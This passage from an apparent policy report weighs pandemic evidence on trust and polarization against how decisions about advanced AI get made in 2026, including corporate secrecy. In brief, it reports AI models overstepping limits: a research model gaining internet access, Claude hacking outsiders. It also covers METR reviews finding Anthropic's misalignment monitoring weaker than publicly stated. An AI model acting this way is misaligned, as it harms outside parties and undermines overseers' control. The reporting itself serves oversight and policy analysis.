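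This is some of the best evidence that polarization can cause deaths by making people less likely to follow health advice. Republicans and Democrats in Ohio had the same governor and the same state rules, so differences in state policy cannot easily explain the gap between them. The gap also appeared only after people could choose whether to get vaccinated, which fits surveys showing that Republicans were less willing to do so.

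The study has important gaps, though. Wallace and colleagues did not know who had been vaccinated or what each person died of, and could not adjust for income, illness or health insurance. Nearly all of the difference came from Ohio. In Florida it was small and mostly too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

Some of the gap that Wallace and colleagues measured may also have causes older than the pandemic. *The political polarization of health outcomes in the USA* (Elder and O'Brian, 2026) followed Americans who were mostly in their early forties by 2022. Conservatives were about as healthy as liberals around 2008 but less healthy by 2018, partly because people in poor health had become more conservative. Between 2020 and 2022, the most conservative were more likely to die of disease, and COVID-19 did not account for all of the difference. A slow trend like this could widen the gap but would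 not readily explain why it opened in the summer of 2021.

Elder and O'Brian also report that Republicans trusted their own doctors less and were less willing to seek care for illnesses unrelated to COVID-19. If distrust explains part of the health gap, most of its harm may come from thousands of missed appointments rather than from a single crisis.

Research on polarization during the pandemic is limited. A systematic review, *Polarization and health-related behaviors and outcomes during the COVID-19 pandemic*, found only nine eligible studies. All were cross-sectional, meaning they compared people or places without following them over time. None came from Africa, Asia, Latin America or Oceania.

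### Misleading stories that fact-checkers left alone

Many people blamed false stories on social media for low vaccination in the United States. Allen, Watts and Rand (2024) tested that explanation in *Quantifying the impact of misinformation and vaccine-skeptical content on Facebook*. They measured both how persuasive stories were and how many people saw them, because a story can put large numbers of people off a vaccine only if it is persuasive and widely seen.

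In experiments, 18,725 participants saw headlines from 130 stories about vaccines and said whether they intended to get vaccinated. The more a headline suggested that the vaccine was bad for people's health, the more it reduced that intention, whether or not the headline was true. The researchers used these results to predict the effect of 13,206 links that circulated widely on Facebook in the first three months of 2021, then combined each prediction with the number of people who had viewed the link.

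Facebook stories that fact-checkers had flagged as false reduced the intention to get vaccinated by an estimated 0.05 percentage points per user, according to CIDRAP, an infectious disease research centre at the University of Minnesota. Unflagged stories that cast doubt on vaccines reduced it by 2.28 points, about 46 times as much. The flagged stories did more harm per view, but they received only 8.7 million of 2.7 billion views, or 0.3 percent. Many of the unflagged stories came from respected news outlets. A *Chicago Tribune* story about a healthy doctor who died two weeks after getting a vaccine received more than six times as many views as all the flagged stories combined.

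MIT Sloan's *Misleading COVID-19 headlines from mainstream sources did more harm on Facebook* (2024) points out that the news article itself made clear that the cause of death was uncertain, but most people on Facebook probably never opened it. MIT Sloan also reports an exploratory estimate that as many as 3 million more Americans might have been vaccinated without such stories.

These are predictions from survey answers, and people do not always do what they say they will. The result may also understate the effect false stories would have without fact-checking, because Facebook showed posts to fewer people once fact-checkers had flagged them.

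The study supports Simon and Altay's argument that content needs an audience, since familiar outlets did far more damage than obscure ones. But it is less reassuring about the effects of information in general, because mostly accurate stories seem to have changed millions of people's intentions during a crisis. A tool that only detects falsehoods would not have caught those stories. Similarly, Costello and colleagues found that chatbots could still raise belief in conspiracy theories when the researchers restricted them to true facts.

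### Britain's lost month

Evidence about how governments made decisions during the pandemic comes mostly from inquiries and histories. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report* examines the main decisions of the British government and the governments of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland, and how they were made. The inquiry's chair, the former judge Heather Hallett, sums up the four governments' response as "too little, too late" and calls February 2020 "a lost month".

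By then scientific advisers knew that the virus had spread beyond China and was causing far more serious illness there than official figures showed. All four governments knew that up to 80 percent of the population would catch it in a reasonable worst case, according to the broadcaster KION. Yet the Cabinet did not meet during the school holiday that month, and Prime Minister Boris Johnson chaired no meetings of Cobra, the government's emergency committee, according to The Week's *Five things we learned from the Covid Inquiry report*.

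The delay was harmful because infections were growing exponentially. If infections double every three and a half days, 1,000 new cases a day become 4,000 a week later. Britain went into lockdown on 23 March. The Week reports that, according to scientific models, a lockdown one week earlier would have halved deaths in the first wave. In the press release *Inquiry publishes second report and 19 recommendations* (2025), the Inquiry says that lockdowns saved lives but became inevitable only because of what the four governments had done and failed to do beforehand.

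Public distrust explains little of this inaction, because in February the governments had not yet asked people to do much. Leaders, however, trusted others too much. Ministers had the warning but did not act on it, partly because they believed misleading assurances that the country was ready for a pandemic. The governments of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland relied too much on London to take the lead.

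Officials also misjudged the public. Some feared that people would tire of restrictions that began too early, an idea known as "behavioural fatigue". In March 2020 more than 600 behavioural scientists signed an open letter asking the government for its evidence. Most people followed the lockdown when it came. Charron and colleagues describe a similar failure of trust in Spain, where the chief epidemiologist defended closing children's parks in Madrid by saying that there weren't enough police to put an officer on every corner. A government that expects disobedience may act too late, or choose a harsher rule than it needs.

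The inquiry judges decisions in hindsight, and Hallett accepts that a fair judgment must consider what leaders knew at the time. Because it studies only one country, its evidence can show that British ministers reasoned badly, but not whether ministers in a more trusting or less divided country would have reasoned better.

### How polarization could affect leaders

Charron and colleagues suggest three ways polarization could lead to worse choices. In one, governments may fail to win the opposition's support for costly measures. After Spain's strict lockdown in the spring of 2020, its minority government could not get the votes to extend the state of emergency and handed control of the pandemic response to the regions.

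Leaders may also put their own supporters first because they expect only hostility from everyone else. On 8 March 2020, Spain's left-wing government let huge marches for International Women's Day go ahead despite warnings about the virus. Later that year, Madrid's conservative regional government reopened the indoor areas of bars and restaurants against scientific advice, which pleased the hospitality industry. Finally, leaders may push aside experts whose advice is politically inconvenient. The Trump administration pressed the Food and Drug Administration to authorise treatments that scientists advised against.

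These examples are plausible, but Charron and colleagues chose them to illustrate a theory that their regional data only partly supported. Regions where the parties disagreed strongly about European integration had more excess deaths, but the researchers found little evidence that wide differences between left and right did harm.

Leaders also make some of these mistakes without polarization. During the 2009 swine flu outbreak, the French government spent about €1.5 billion on vaccines. When the disease proved milder than expected, critics accused the health minister of wasting money. A minister who remembers that episode has a reason to wait for more evidence the next time.

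### When experts dismiss dissent

Princeton political scientists Stephen Macedo and Frances Lee argue in *In Covid's Wake* (2025) that officials and experts in the United States settled on a policy too quickly and then treated reasonable doubts about it as dangerous. A 2019 World Health Organization review had rated the evidence for most social distancing measures as weak. Governments adopted such measures on a huge scale a few months later and, in Macedo and Lee's view, never properly weighed the harm to schoolchildren, workers and the poor.

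Their best-known example is the Great Barrington Declaration of October 2020, in which three scientists from Harvard, Oxford and Stanford proposed protecting the old and the sick while everyone else returned to normal life. Days later Francis Collins, who led the National Institutes of Health, wrote to his colleague Anthony Fauci that the proposal by these "fringe epidemiologists" needed a "quick and devastating published take down". Macedo and Lee also compared American states and found that, before vaccines arrived, Democratic states had kept stricter rules for longer than Republican states but had similar death rates.

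Polarization is part of Macedo and Lee's explanation. Once Trump demanded that schools reopen, for example, many of his opponents found it hard to consider the idea on its merits. If they are right, affective polarization impaired the choice of policies as well as compliance with them, and did so among highly educated people who trusted science.

Critics reply that officials had good reasons to reject the Declaration. The John Snow Memorandum, which a group of scientists published in *The Lancet* that same month, called the Declaration's approach "a dangerous fallacy". Millions of vulnerable people live with younger relatives, and the Declaration did not say convincingly how to keep them safe. The scientists who wrote the Declaration did have an audience. They met the US health secretary the day after they signed it, and one of them, Jay Bhattacharya, later became director of the agency Collins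 had led.

Critics also dispute the comparison of states. The virus struck New York and New Jersey in the spring of 2020, before doctors knew how to treat it, which raised Democratic states' death toll for reasons that had little to do with their rules. Many people everywhere also kept their distance without being ordered to, which makes the effect of orders hard to measure.

Other research partly supports each side. In their study of American states, Bollyky and colleagues found that states with broader restrictions had fewer infections. They estimated that Oklahoma, which used the fewest restrictions, would have had about a third fewer infections with California's policies, with an uncertainty range of 2 to 63 percent. They found no such link with deaths, and no sign that restrictions had reduced states' economic output. However, restaurant closures were associated with lower employment,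 and several restrictions were associated with lower mathematics scores among nine-year-olds. *In trust we trust* (Zaki, Nicoli and colleagues, 2022) compared policies across countries and concluded that strict measures were central to limiting excess deaths.

The Declaration may have deserved a better hearing even if it was a bad proposal. When the head of a funding agency calls three professors "fringe", a junior scientist with a narrower doubt, such as whether primary schools should stay closed for so long, has a reason to keep quiet. This would matter if experts disagreed about whether a safety test on an AI model was sound, because officials who discouraged the sceptics could reach agreement quickly and never learn that the sceptics had found a real fault.

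The pandemic therefore supports the second link unevenly. There is fairly good evidence that distrust and polarization weakened compliance, particularly with vaccination in the United States. The evidence that they led to worse choices is mostly examples. In one of these, Britain's lost month, the leaders' own reasoning seems to have been the main problem. How much a decision about advanced AI would depend on public compliance is a separate question.

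### Poor responses also lower trust

Where studies find low trust alongside bad results, the bad results may have caused the low trust. *Trust, Governance, and the Covid‐19 Pandemic* (Weinberg, 2022) surveyed British citizens at the start of the pandemic and again twenty months later. Trust in politicians had fallen, and the change was closely linked to how well people thought the government had performed. Casey cites a comparison of countries which found that people trusted their government's COVID-19 policy less where more people had died.

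According to KION, the Inquiry found that politicians and advisers who broke their own rules weakened public confidence and made people more likely to ignore restrictions. A bad choice by leaders can therefore cause distrust that reduces compliance with the next decision.

The timing of surveys makes this problem worse. Bollyky and colleagues used survey answers about trust from 2017 to 2021, so some people may have answered after seeing how their government handled the virus. Casey used measures of trust from before the pandemic where possible, and still found that higher trust in government was associated with fewer deaths. This makes it less likely that the whole pattern comes from people judging their government by how it handled the virus.

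The pandemic did not lower trust everywhere. *Social and political trust diverge during a crisis* describes research in which contact with COVID-19 raised trust between people in Italy and South Korea but lowered it in China. In Sweden, trust in other people and in institutions both rose, even among groups politically far from the governing parties.

Good government could also produce both high trust and good results. Honest and competent governments tend to earn trust, and they would probably manage a pandemic better even if nobody trusted them. Suppose half of the difference in results between trusting and distrustful countries comes from trust itself and half from the quality of their governments. If deepfakes made people distrust a government that was as honest and competent as before, the harm would be only half as large as a comparison of countries suggests.

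Some evidence about individuals links trust to behaviour more directly. Charron and colleagues note that during the Ebola outbreaks in Liberia and Congo, people who distrusted their government took fewer precautions and followed fewer of its rules. They faced the same disease and the same authorities as their more trusting neighbours. But they may have differed in other ways, such as having been treated worse by officials, so even this comparison does not prove that distrust caused the difference.

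### When trust is too high

High trust increases the effect of a policy, whether the policy is good or bad. Suppose a government's advice has an 80 percent chance of being right. If everyone followed it, right advice would save 1,000 lives and wrong advice would cause 1,000 deaths. When 60 percent of people follow whatever the government says, the average result is 0.6 × (0.8 × 1,000 − 0.2 × 1,000), or 360 lives saved. When 90 percent follow it, the average rises to 540, but wrong advice causes 900 deaths instead of 600.

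If the advice is right only 40 percent of the time, more trust makes the average outcome worse. An average of 120 lives are lost when 60 percent of people follow it, and 180 when 90 percent do. Results are best when people can tell good advice from bad. If 90 percent follow right advice but only 30 percent follow wrong advice, a government that is right 80 percent of the time saves 660 lives on average (0.8 × 900 − 0.2 × 300). These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why a society needs people who can judge advice well, as well as high trust.

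In Brazil, trust in a leader may have done harm. President Jair Bolsonaro repeatedly dismissed the danger of the virus. Lima, Costa and colleagues (2024), in *Presidential election results in 2018-2022 and its association with excess mortality*, found that towns and cities where he had won more of the vote had higher peaks of excess deaths. Because these figures cover whole towns and cities, they cannot show that his own voters were the ones who died. If they were, greater trust in the president would have made the outcome worse, and his supporters' distrust of health experts would be only part of the explanation.

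In Sweden, high trust helped a relatively unusual policy survive. The government relied mainly on recommendations rather than a lockdown, which Charron and colleagues think was possible because Swedes trust one another. In 2020 Sweden had far more deaths per person than Norway, Finland or Denmark, but over three years its excess deaths were among the lower figures in Europe. Researchers still disagree about whether the policy was a mistake, but public trust would have helped sustain it either way.

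Trust between people can also help a disease spread. Casey describes research in which infections peaked sooner in countries where some kinds of trust were high, because people who trust each other mix more freely. Infections also peaked early where trust was very low. In the United States, the virus spread faster during the first months in counties with strong social ties, but fewer people there died. Trust can therefore have opposite effects on different parts of the same crisis.

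### Rehearsing a crisis

Real crises are rare and differ from one another, so some researchers rehearse invented ones. *Epistemic Security for Crisis Resilience* (Seger, 2026) presents the results of the Demos workshops that produced the scenario of a run on British banks. The experts also worked through three other scenarios. In one, a far-right group carries out a chemical attack and deepfakes make a minority appear responsible. In another, a foreign power uses its control of digital infrastructure to cripple essential services. In the last, AI corrupts digital records until courts can no longer tell which evidence is real.

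For each scenario, participants mapped how citizens, governments, platforms, service providers and hostile groups would affect one another, then added possible remedies to see where they might interrupt the crisis. Seger reports that seven areas for action came up in all four:

- local and regional news
- media literacy
- proof of where content and data come from
- cybersecurity
- management of risks from AI
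- plans for how online platforms should act in a crisis
- preparation within government

In the courtroom scenario, judges would decide badly because they lacked reliable evidence, even if the public were fully trusting and obedient. Most pandemic research leaves this problem out. Officials judging an AI safety test from records that somebody might have altered would face it too.

Like the bank run, these scenarios can help governments prepare, but they are not evidence that damaged information has made real decisions worse. The organisers asked experts to explore how failures of information could start or worsen a crisis, so every scenario included such a failure. Seven remedies came up in all four scenarios, which shows that they suit crises of this kind, but not that they would have helped Britain in February 2020, when ministers already had the warning.

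## Who decides about advanced AI, and how much the public's judgment counts

The best evidence from the pandemic is about public compliance, but a chief executive can stop an AI training run without it, by sending a message to the staff. If most decisions about advanced AI work this way, the public's confusion and distrust might have little effect on them, and the third link would fail.

### The case that a few people decide

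In late 2026 Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026). Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of text. Chief executive Dario Amodei said he wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. He said no particular incident had prompted the delay.

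Only a handful of companies can train the most advanced models, so a small group of executives and officials could halt all the leading training runs. They also have better information than the public. An official who can call the engineers behind a safety test has little need to rely on what strangers post about it. The journalist Alan Rusbridger argues that expertise on a dangerous technology tends to stay inside the organisations that use it. In 2008 few British MPs understood the financial derivatives that had crashed the economy, and in 2013, when Edward Snowden revealed mass surveillance, few understood what the intelligence agencies were collecting (Rusbridger, in *Politicians have got no hope when it comes to AI*).

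Public opinion has also had little visible effect on American law. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) describes a survey of 1,000 registered voters in which 58 percent opposed companies building superintelligent AI, but Congress has passed no law to stop them. If public opposition has changed so little, it may not matter much how well informed the public is.

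### What leaders still need from the public

The public can also matter even when it has no part in the original decision, because a decision has to last. Suppose, using invented numbers, that officials have an 80 percent chance of judging the halted training run correctly, and that a correct order has a 90 percent chance of surviving because enough voters and legislators accept it. The chance of a correct order that lasts is then 0.8 × 0.9, or 72 percent. If public distrust cuts the order's chance of surviving to 70 percent, the combined chance falls to 56 percent, even though the officials judge as well as before. If the officials rely on the same poor information as everyone else, and their chance of judging correctly also drops to 70 percent, the combined chance is 49 percent.

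Treaties need especially broad support. In the United States, two thirds of the senators voting must approve one, so 34 senators can block it if all 100 vote. Neither party has held 67 seats since the 1960s. A president can make a looser agreement without the Senate, but the next president can drop it. Affective polarization could therefore prevent a lasting treaty even if every expert in government favoured it.

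Voters also influence which problems politicians work on. Data centres featured in major races before the 2026 midterms, according to *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026). Because people can't see how an unreleased model behaved in a test, voters may push politicians towards more visible problems, such as a data centre at the edge of town.

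Those who expect a few leaders to make the key decisions may also underestimate how much those leaders rely on the same information as the public. Rusbridger, a former national newspaper editor, could have asked people in Parliament how many of Britain's 650 MPs had the expertise to question AI companies. Instead he asked ChatGPT, which the public also uses, and it named one. Forethought describes how this could affect whole institutions. Colleagues tend to have similar sources and blind spots, so an office can end up with a distorted picture even if it never officially adopts a bad AI tool.

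Access to insiders doesn't guarantee accurate information either. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) recounts a critic's complaint about a letter Anthropic sent to Congress after Claude had hacked outsiders. The letter blamed a misconfiguration rather than misaligned goals, and the company later walked it back. Amodei accepted that the company could have handled the matter better. A legislator who had read only that letter would have been worse informed than a member of the public who followed the news.

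Forethought distinguishes raising the "floor", which means improving everyone's understanding, from raising the "ceiling", which means improving that of the clearest thinkers. When only a few people decide, the ceiling still may not matter most, because the clearest thinkers are often not the people who decide, as in Britain's lost month. Even an excellent forecasting tool for specialists would achieve little if a president's staff ignored it. In the case of the halted run, the understanding of a few hundred legislators, officials and executives may matter most, and they are neither the general public nor the best experts. The floor matters more for a treaty that has to outlast several elections.

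### How AI differs from the pandemic

A pandemic measure can work even if many people ignore it. If each infected person would normally infect three others, an outbreak shrinks once people cut their risky contacts by more than two thirds overall, largely regardless of who makes the cuts. But a pause in AI development could fail if a single capable company carried on. If each company independently has a 95 percent chance of complying, the chance that all comply is about 77 percent with five companies (0.95⁵) and about 36 percent with twenty (0.95²⁰).

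AI policy therefore requires far fewer people to comply than a lockdown does, but nearly all of them must do so. Public distrust has little effect on whether five companies obey an order, as long as the government is willing to enforce it. This would change if dangerous models became free to download or cheap to train, because governments would then need the cooperation of many more people.

The harm is also harder to see. In 2020 people could watch hospitals fill up, and many knew someone who had died. An AI system can fail an alarming safety test without anyone outside the company noticing. People then have to rely on what others tell them, so a loss of trust could do more damage than it would if they could see the danger for themselves.

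Experts also agree less about AI than they did about the pandemic. Epidemiologists argued over school closures, but hardly any doubted that the virus could kill millions of people. AI researchers disagree about whether advanced AI could kill that many. Rusbridger notes that some of AI's creators put the chance of human extinction within a decade at 10 percent, while others regard such figures as guesswork. Advice to "trust the experts" is little help here, because people can find a qualified expert who supports almost any view.

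The pandemic and AI differ most in who has the facts. Chinese scientists published the coronavirus genome in January 2020, and laboratories around the world could then study it. Nobody outside an AI company can study an unreleased model without the company's permission. In September 2026, Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to a leading British AI safety institute for testing, according to *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026).

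These differences make the pandemic a weaker guide to AI than it first appears. Decisions about AI depend less on how the public behaves and more on whether leaders choose well and whether people believe a few informants.

### Four decisions of 2026

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, as Lawfare reported in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). The models returned 19 days later, on 1 July. Congress did not vote on the decision, and voters had too little time to have much influence. Officials also seem to have acted before the government had settled how to judge such cases, since its framework for reviewing advanced models is dated 31 July, seven weeks after the order. Better public understanding would probably have made no difference,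 but clearer criteria might have.

OpenAI's managers decided to pause training in September. According to the company's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the pause ran from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model had gained limited internet access. OpenAI held the evidence and decided when to stop and when it was safe to restart. Fear of bad publicity may have influenced the company, but the public had no formal role. The pause did not need any legislator's support, and President Trump's opposition to "putting on brakes" did not prevent it.

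The public has a much larger role in deciding the fate of the proposed Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, because its supporters have to win votes in Congress and keep their own seats. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the bill in September. It would ban superintelligence and systems with certain "precursor" traits, and pause advanced development, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026). The bill has not become law, and in November Casar said a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI was a priority for the next Congress.

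To write a sensible list of precursor traits, legislators would need to know what current models can do, and companies hold much of that information. Chris Painter, president of the evaluation group METR, told a Senate hearing in September that having reliable facts about what people had observed AI systems doing was critical for policymakers (Painter (2026), in *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*).

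The fourth decision is still at an early stage. On 30 November the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. Britain will use its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use, according to the Prime Minister's Office in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). Ministers and diplomats would negotiate it. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reported that Burnham wants these principles to precede a British AI bill, so Parliament may have to wait for a bill to debate and amend.

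Parliament has had trouble getting simple answers. David Reed, a Conservative MP, asked whether the Foreign Secretary had talked to his American counterparts about Anthropic's delay or about proposals to let the US government halt AI development. The minister Chris Elmore replied that Britain regularly talked to the United States about AI, but did not say whether either subject had come up (Reed and Elmore (2026), in *USA*). Elmore also wrote that Britain's AI Security Institute continues to test the world's most capable models before companies deploy them. Anthropic's refusal in September suggests that this testing depends on the companies' consent.

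In the two cases that took effect, a few people acted within days or weeks, with almost no public involvement. The two proposals that could bind companies for years need wider support and are not yet in force. Four cases are too few to establish a rule, but they fit the view that public knowledge and trust matter less for emergency orders than for lasting laws and agreements.

### What Americans think about AI

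Most Americans want more caution. The polling centre AP-NORC surveyed 2,140 adults in late September 2026, and 64 percent said AI was developing too quickly and 8 percent said too slowly (Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). About eight in ten thought it very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control. The share who thought AI was moving too fast was nearly the same in February, at 63 percent (Pew Research Center (2026), in *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly*).

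Republicans and Democrats also both express concern about AI, though the gap between them varies from poll to poll. The table includes figures from YouGov (2026), an earlier Pew survey reported in *Both Republicans and Democrats are more concerned than excited about AI* (2026), and a Politico poll described in Landymore's *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (2026). Politico grouped people by their 2024 vote rather than by party.

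| View | Democrats or Harris voters | Republicans or Trump voters |
|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited about AI (Pew, June 2025) | 51% | 50% |
| AI is advancing too quickly (YouGov, May–June 2026) | 71% | 66% |
| AI is developing too quickly (AP-NORC, September 2026) | 76% | 54% |
| At least a moderate chance that AI could destroy humanity (Politico, September 2026) | 70% | 60% |
| Development should pause (Politico, September 2026) | 58% | 44% |

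Only 26 percent of people in the Politico poll thought AI leaders were talking about extinction as a marketing stunt, so the public is not simply dismissing the industry's warnings. But none of these questions tested what people know. Someone can sensibly want caution without knowing what happened in a particular safety test or whether a proposed law would help.

Americans agree much more on being careful with AI than on who should oversee it. In one Fox News poll, 80 percent of voters preferred a careful approach to AI over a rapid one meant to stay ahead of countries like China. But 28 percent wanted the technology industry to oversee AI, 26 percent state governments, 24 percent Congress and 11 percent the president. In an AP-NORC poll, 23 percent trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21 percent trusted the Republicans more, and 39 percent trusted neither. A federal order to halt a training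 run would match the public's preference for caution but come from institutions that many people don't trust to handle AI.

AI probably did not cause this distrust. Another Fox News poll found that 63 percent of voters lacked confidence in the federal government's ability to regulate AI properly, and that this view had barely changed since 2023, even though chatbot use grew greatly over that time.

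### Whether AI is becoming a partisan issue

The gap between the parties on whether AI is moving too fast was 5 points in YouGov's poll and 22 points in AP-NORC's four months later. Republicans may have followed Trump, who spent September arguing against a slowdown. But the pollsters asked different questions of different samples, so part of the change may not be real. One pollster would have to repeat its own question to show how much of it is.

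Another possible explanation is that people worry more about a powerful technology when they dislike the government that is supposed to control it. From 2021, when Joe Biden was president, Republicans were more worried about AI than Democrats were. By June 2025, a few months into Trump's second term, the two parties were equally worried, and in the 2026 polls Democrats were more worried. Trust in the federal government also shifts with the presidency.

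Politicians have not yet divided neatly by party. The AI Kill Switch Act has a sponsor from each party, and the Senate hearing where Painter testified had a Republican chairman, Josh Hawley, and a senior Democrat, Andy Kim. But the ban on superintelligence comes from two legislators on the left. If voters came to see a pause as a left-wing cause, some Republicans might reject a genuine warning because of who repeated it, as happened with advice on COVID-19 vaccines. Polarization could worsen decisions about AI in this way even if AI-generated content played no part.

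AI companies and their backers have funded both sides of the debate over AI regulation. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in August 2025 that the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, were among the backers of Leading the Future, a group that opposes strict regulation and started with more than $100 million. In February 2026 Anthropic announced a $20 million donation to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. Field experiments suggest that ordinary campaign advertising changes few votes, but the money could still affect policy if legislators avoided the issue for fear of being targeted.

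Lobbying can influence a decision without the public hearing about it. In October 2026, critics attacked a leaked draft bill that Anthropic had shared with Congress. According to Mowshowitz, the bill would have overridden many state laws and made it hard for the federal government to block a model, though it also contained good provisions. Amodei defended the company's wider record, citing its support for a California AI safety law when supporting such laws was politically risky for the company.

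British MPs have raised a similar concern. Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the prime minister, took a global lobbying role at Anthropic while remaining chair of ARIA, a public agency that funds research, much of it on AI. In the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), Chi Onwurah, the chair of the science committee, called this a clear conflict of interest and asked ministers what safeguards they had put in place.

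If a few people decide, the companies need to persuade only those few, and their persuasion would work equally well on the leaders of a calm and well-informed country. Public attention can limit these efforts, as it did when the leak of Anthropic's bill led Amodei to answer his critics at length. Public knowledge could matter in this way even when voters never choose a policy directly.

### Secrecy

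Secrecy may limit good decisions about AI more than public confusion does. Even if there were no fakes and every voter were calm and attentive, a legislator who wanted to check an AI company's safety claims would still be unable to see much of the evidence.

METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, October 2026) examined Anthropic's claim that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment. The reviewers worked only from the internal version of the report. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because its models' abilities were limited, not because of its safeguards. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

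The reviewers thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, because they had seen examples that Anthropic left out of the public version. A careful reader of the public version could therefore have become too confident in the monitoring, even without ever seeing a deepfake or using a chatbot. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but did neither, so in this case readers at least learned of the gap.

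They learned less from a second assessment, in November, of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR published its main conclusions, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying the evidence could help other developers (METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026)).

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of what Anthropic said in August about how much AI was speeding up research. The public version said AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below 2 and added that the true figure might plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. The difference between 1.97 and 2 is trivial, but "not yet" sounds reassuring, while "about double"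 might have alarmed a legislator. In a separate review, METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research (*Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026).

The House of Commons business committee then asked Anthropic for the full November report. Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland refused on 4 December, while accepting that the redactions made METR's work hard for others to verify (White (2026), in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*). The committee's chair, Liam Byrne, replied the same day, asking for a confidential copy by 11 December. Byrne (2026) argued that commercial secrets might justify keeping material from the public but not from a committee whose job is to examine the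 risks.

Governments also withhold information. The White House finished its voluntary framework for testing advanced models by its 1 August deadline but would not disclose what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would use it (Constantin, *The White House says its AI framework is done*, 2026). The nonprofit Protect Democracy sued for the information (Allen, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, 2026). In September the government released 132 pages, but the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus found very little information in them (Marcus, *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, 2026).

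At the end of October the administration declined to produce the key documents, despite a September agreement with Protect Democracy, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. It withheld all 30 records it had found, totaling 60 pages, including the seven-page framework itself. Protect Democracy had also asked for the terms on which companies take part in a related scheme, the identity of the government's "trusted partners" and the legal authority for the arrangement (Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026)). Voters and most legislators cannot judge whether the government has the powers it is using without knowing the legal authority for them.

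Some secrecy is reasonable. A full account of how Anthropic speeds up its research could help competitors move faster, and a detailed list of government tests could help a company train a model to pass them. Disclosure would also leave some questions open. METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to interpret it as a whole.

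Even so, there is better evidence from 2026 of harm from secrecy than of harm from public confusion. Byrne's committee asked for a particular report and could not read it. None of the four decisions offers an equally clear case of officials choosing badly because of a fake, a misleading chatbot or a flood of messages. That may change as the decisions become more public, since a long fight over a treaty would give false stories more time to spread than a 19-day order did.

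The two problems can also make each other worse. When the facts about a safety test are secret, false rumours about it are hard to refute. People who have stopped believing anything may, in turn, put less pressure on companies and governments to release the facts. Confidential access would help legislators, but if Byrne's committee gets the full report, a few MPs will know what it says and everyone else will still have to decide whether to believe them.

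## Whether the damage would last until the decisions are made

Damage that faded within a year would matter little to a treaty that governments sign five years from now. Some damage does seem to fade that quickly. In the 2026 experiments on persuasion, most of the AI's effect on people's opinions was gone after five to ten months. A loss of trust can last much longer. Americans' trust in the federal government has never returned to its 1964 level, but later governments gave people new reasons for distrust, so we can't tell from this record how long the original loss would have lasted on its own.

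### How damage could sustain itself

Early damage could persist because, as Forethought argues, people with poor information tend to choose poor tools. A man who knows little about AI safety tests cannot check a chatbot's answers about them, so he may judge it by how confident it sounds or how often it agrees with him. If its answers also cast doubt on newspapers and rival chatbots, he becomes less likely to check them against other sources. Cults similarly move members into shared housing and cut them off from sceptical friends. Improvements can also compound, as in Forethought's example of the Scientific Revolution, when good methods of inquiry helped people find better ones.

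Later AI systems also train on what earlier ones write. If each generation of models repeats half of the previous generation's false claims and adds 100 new ones, the total settles at 200, where each generation drops as many errors as it adds. If each generation repeats 90 percent, the total settles at 1,000. If companies then stopped adding new errors, about 13 percent of the old ones would remain after three generations in the first case and 73 percent in the second. How long such damage lasts therefore depends on how well companies filter their training data, which outsiders can't easily check.

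Early tools can also win trust that is hard to shift. They shape what users expect, and so what companies can sell. People used to instant, confident answers may think a more honest chatbot is broken because it admits uncertainty more often. A better new tool also starts without a track record, which takes years to build.

People may find it easiest to agree on which AI methods to trust before anyone knows what results those methods will give. Before a safety test, a company and a regulator might both accept an AI system as a neutral judge of the test records. If the system then finds that the company's model broke into outside computers, the company has a reason to discredit it. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* makes a similar argument about power. The United States and China might both prefer a guaranteed 20 percent of the benefits of superintelligence to a 20 percent chance of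 getting everything, but once the race was over, the winner would have no reason to share.

If this is right, a chance to build shared trust could be permanently lost. That chance may already be shrinking, because Grok and Perplexity have judged Republicans' posts inaccurate more often than Democrats', which gives some Republicans a reason to reject AI fact-checking in general.

### A model of decline

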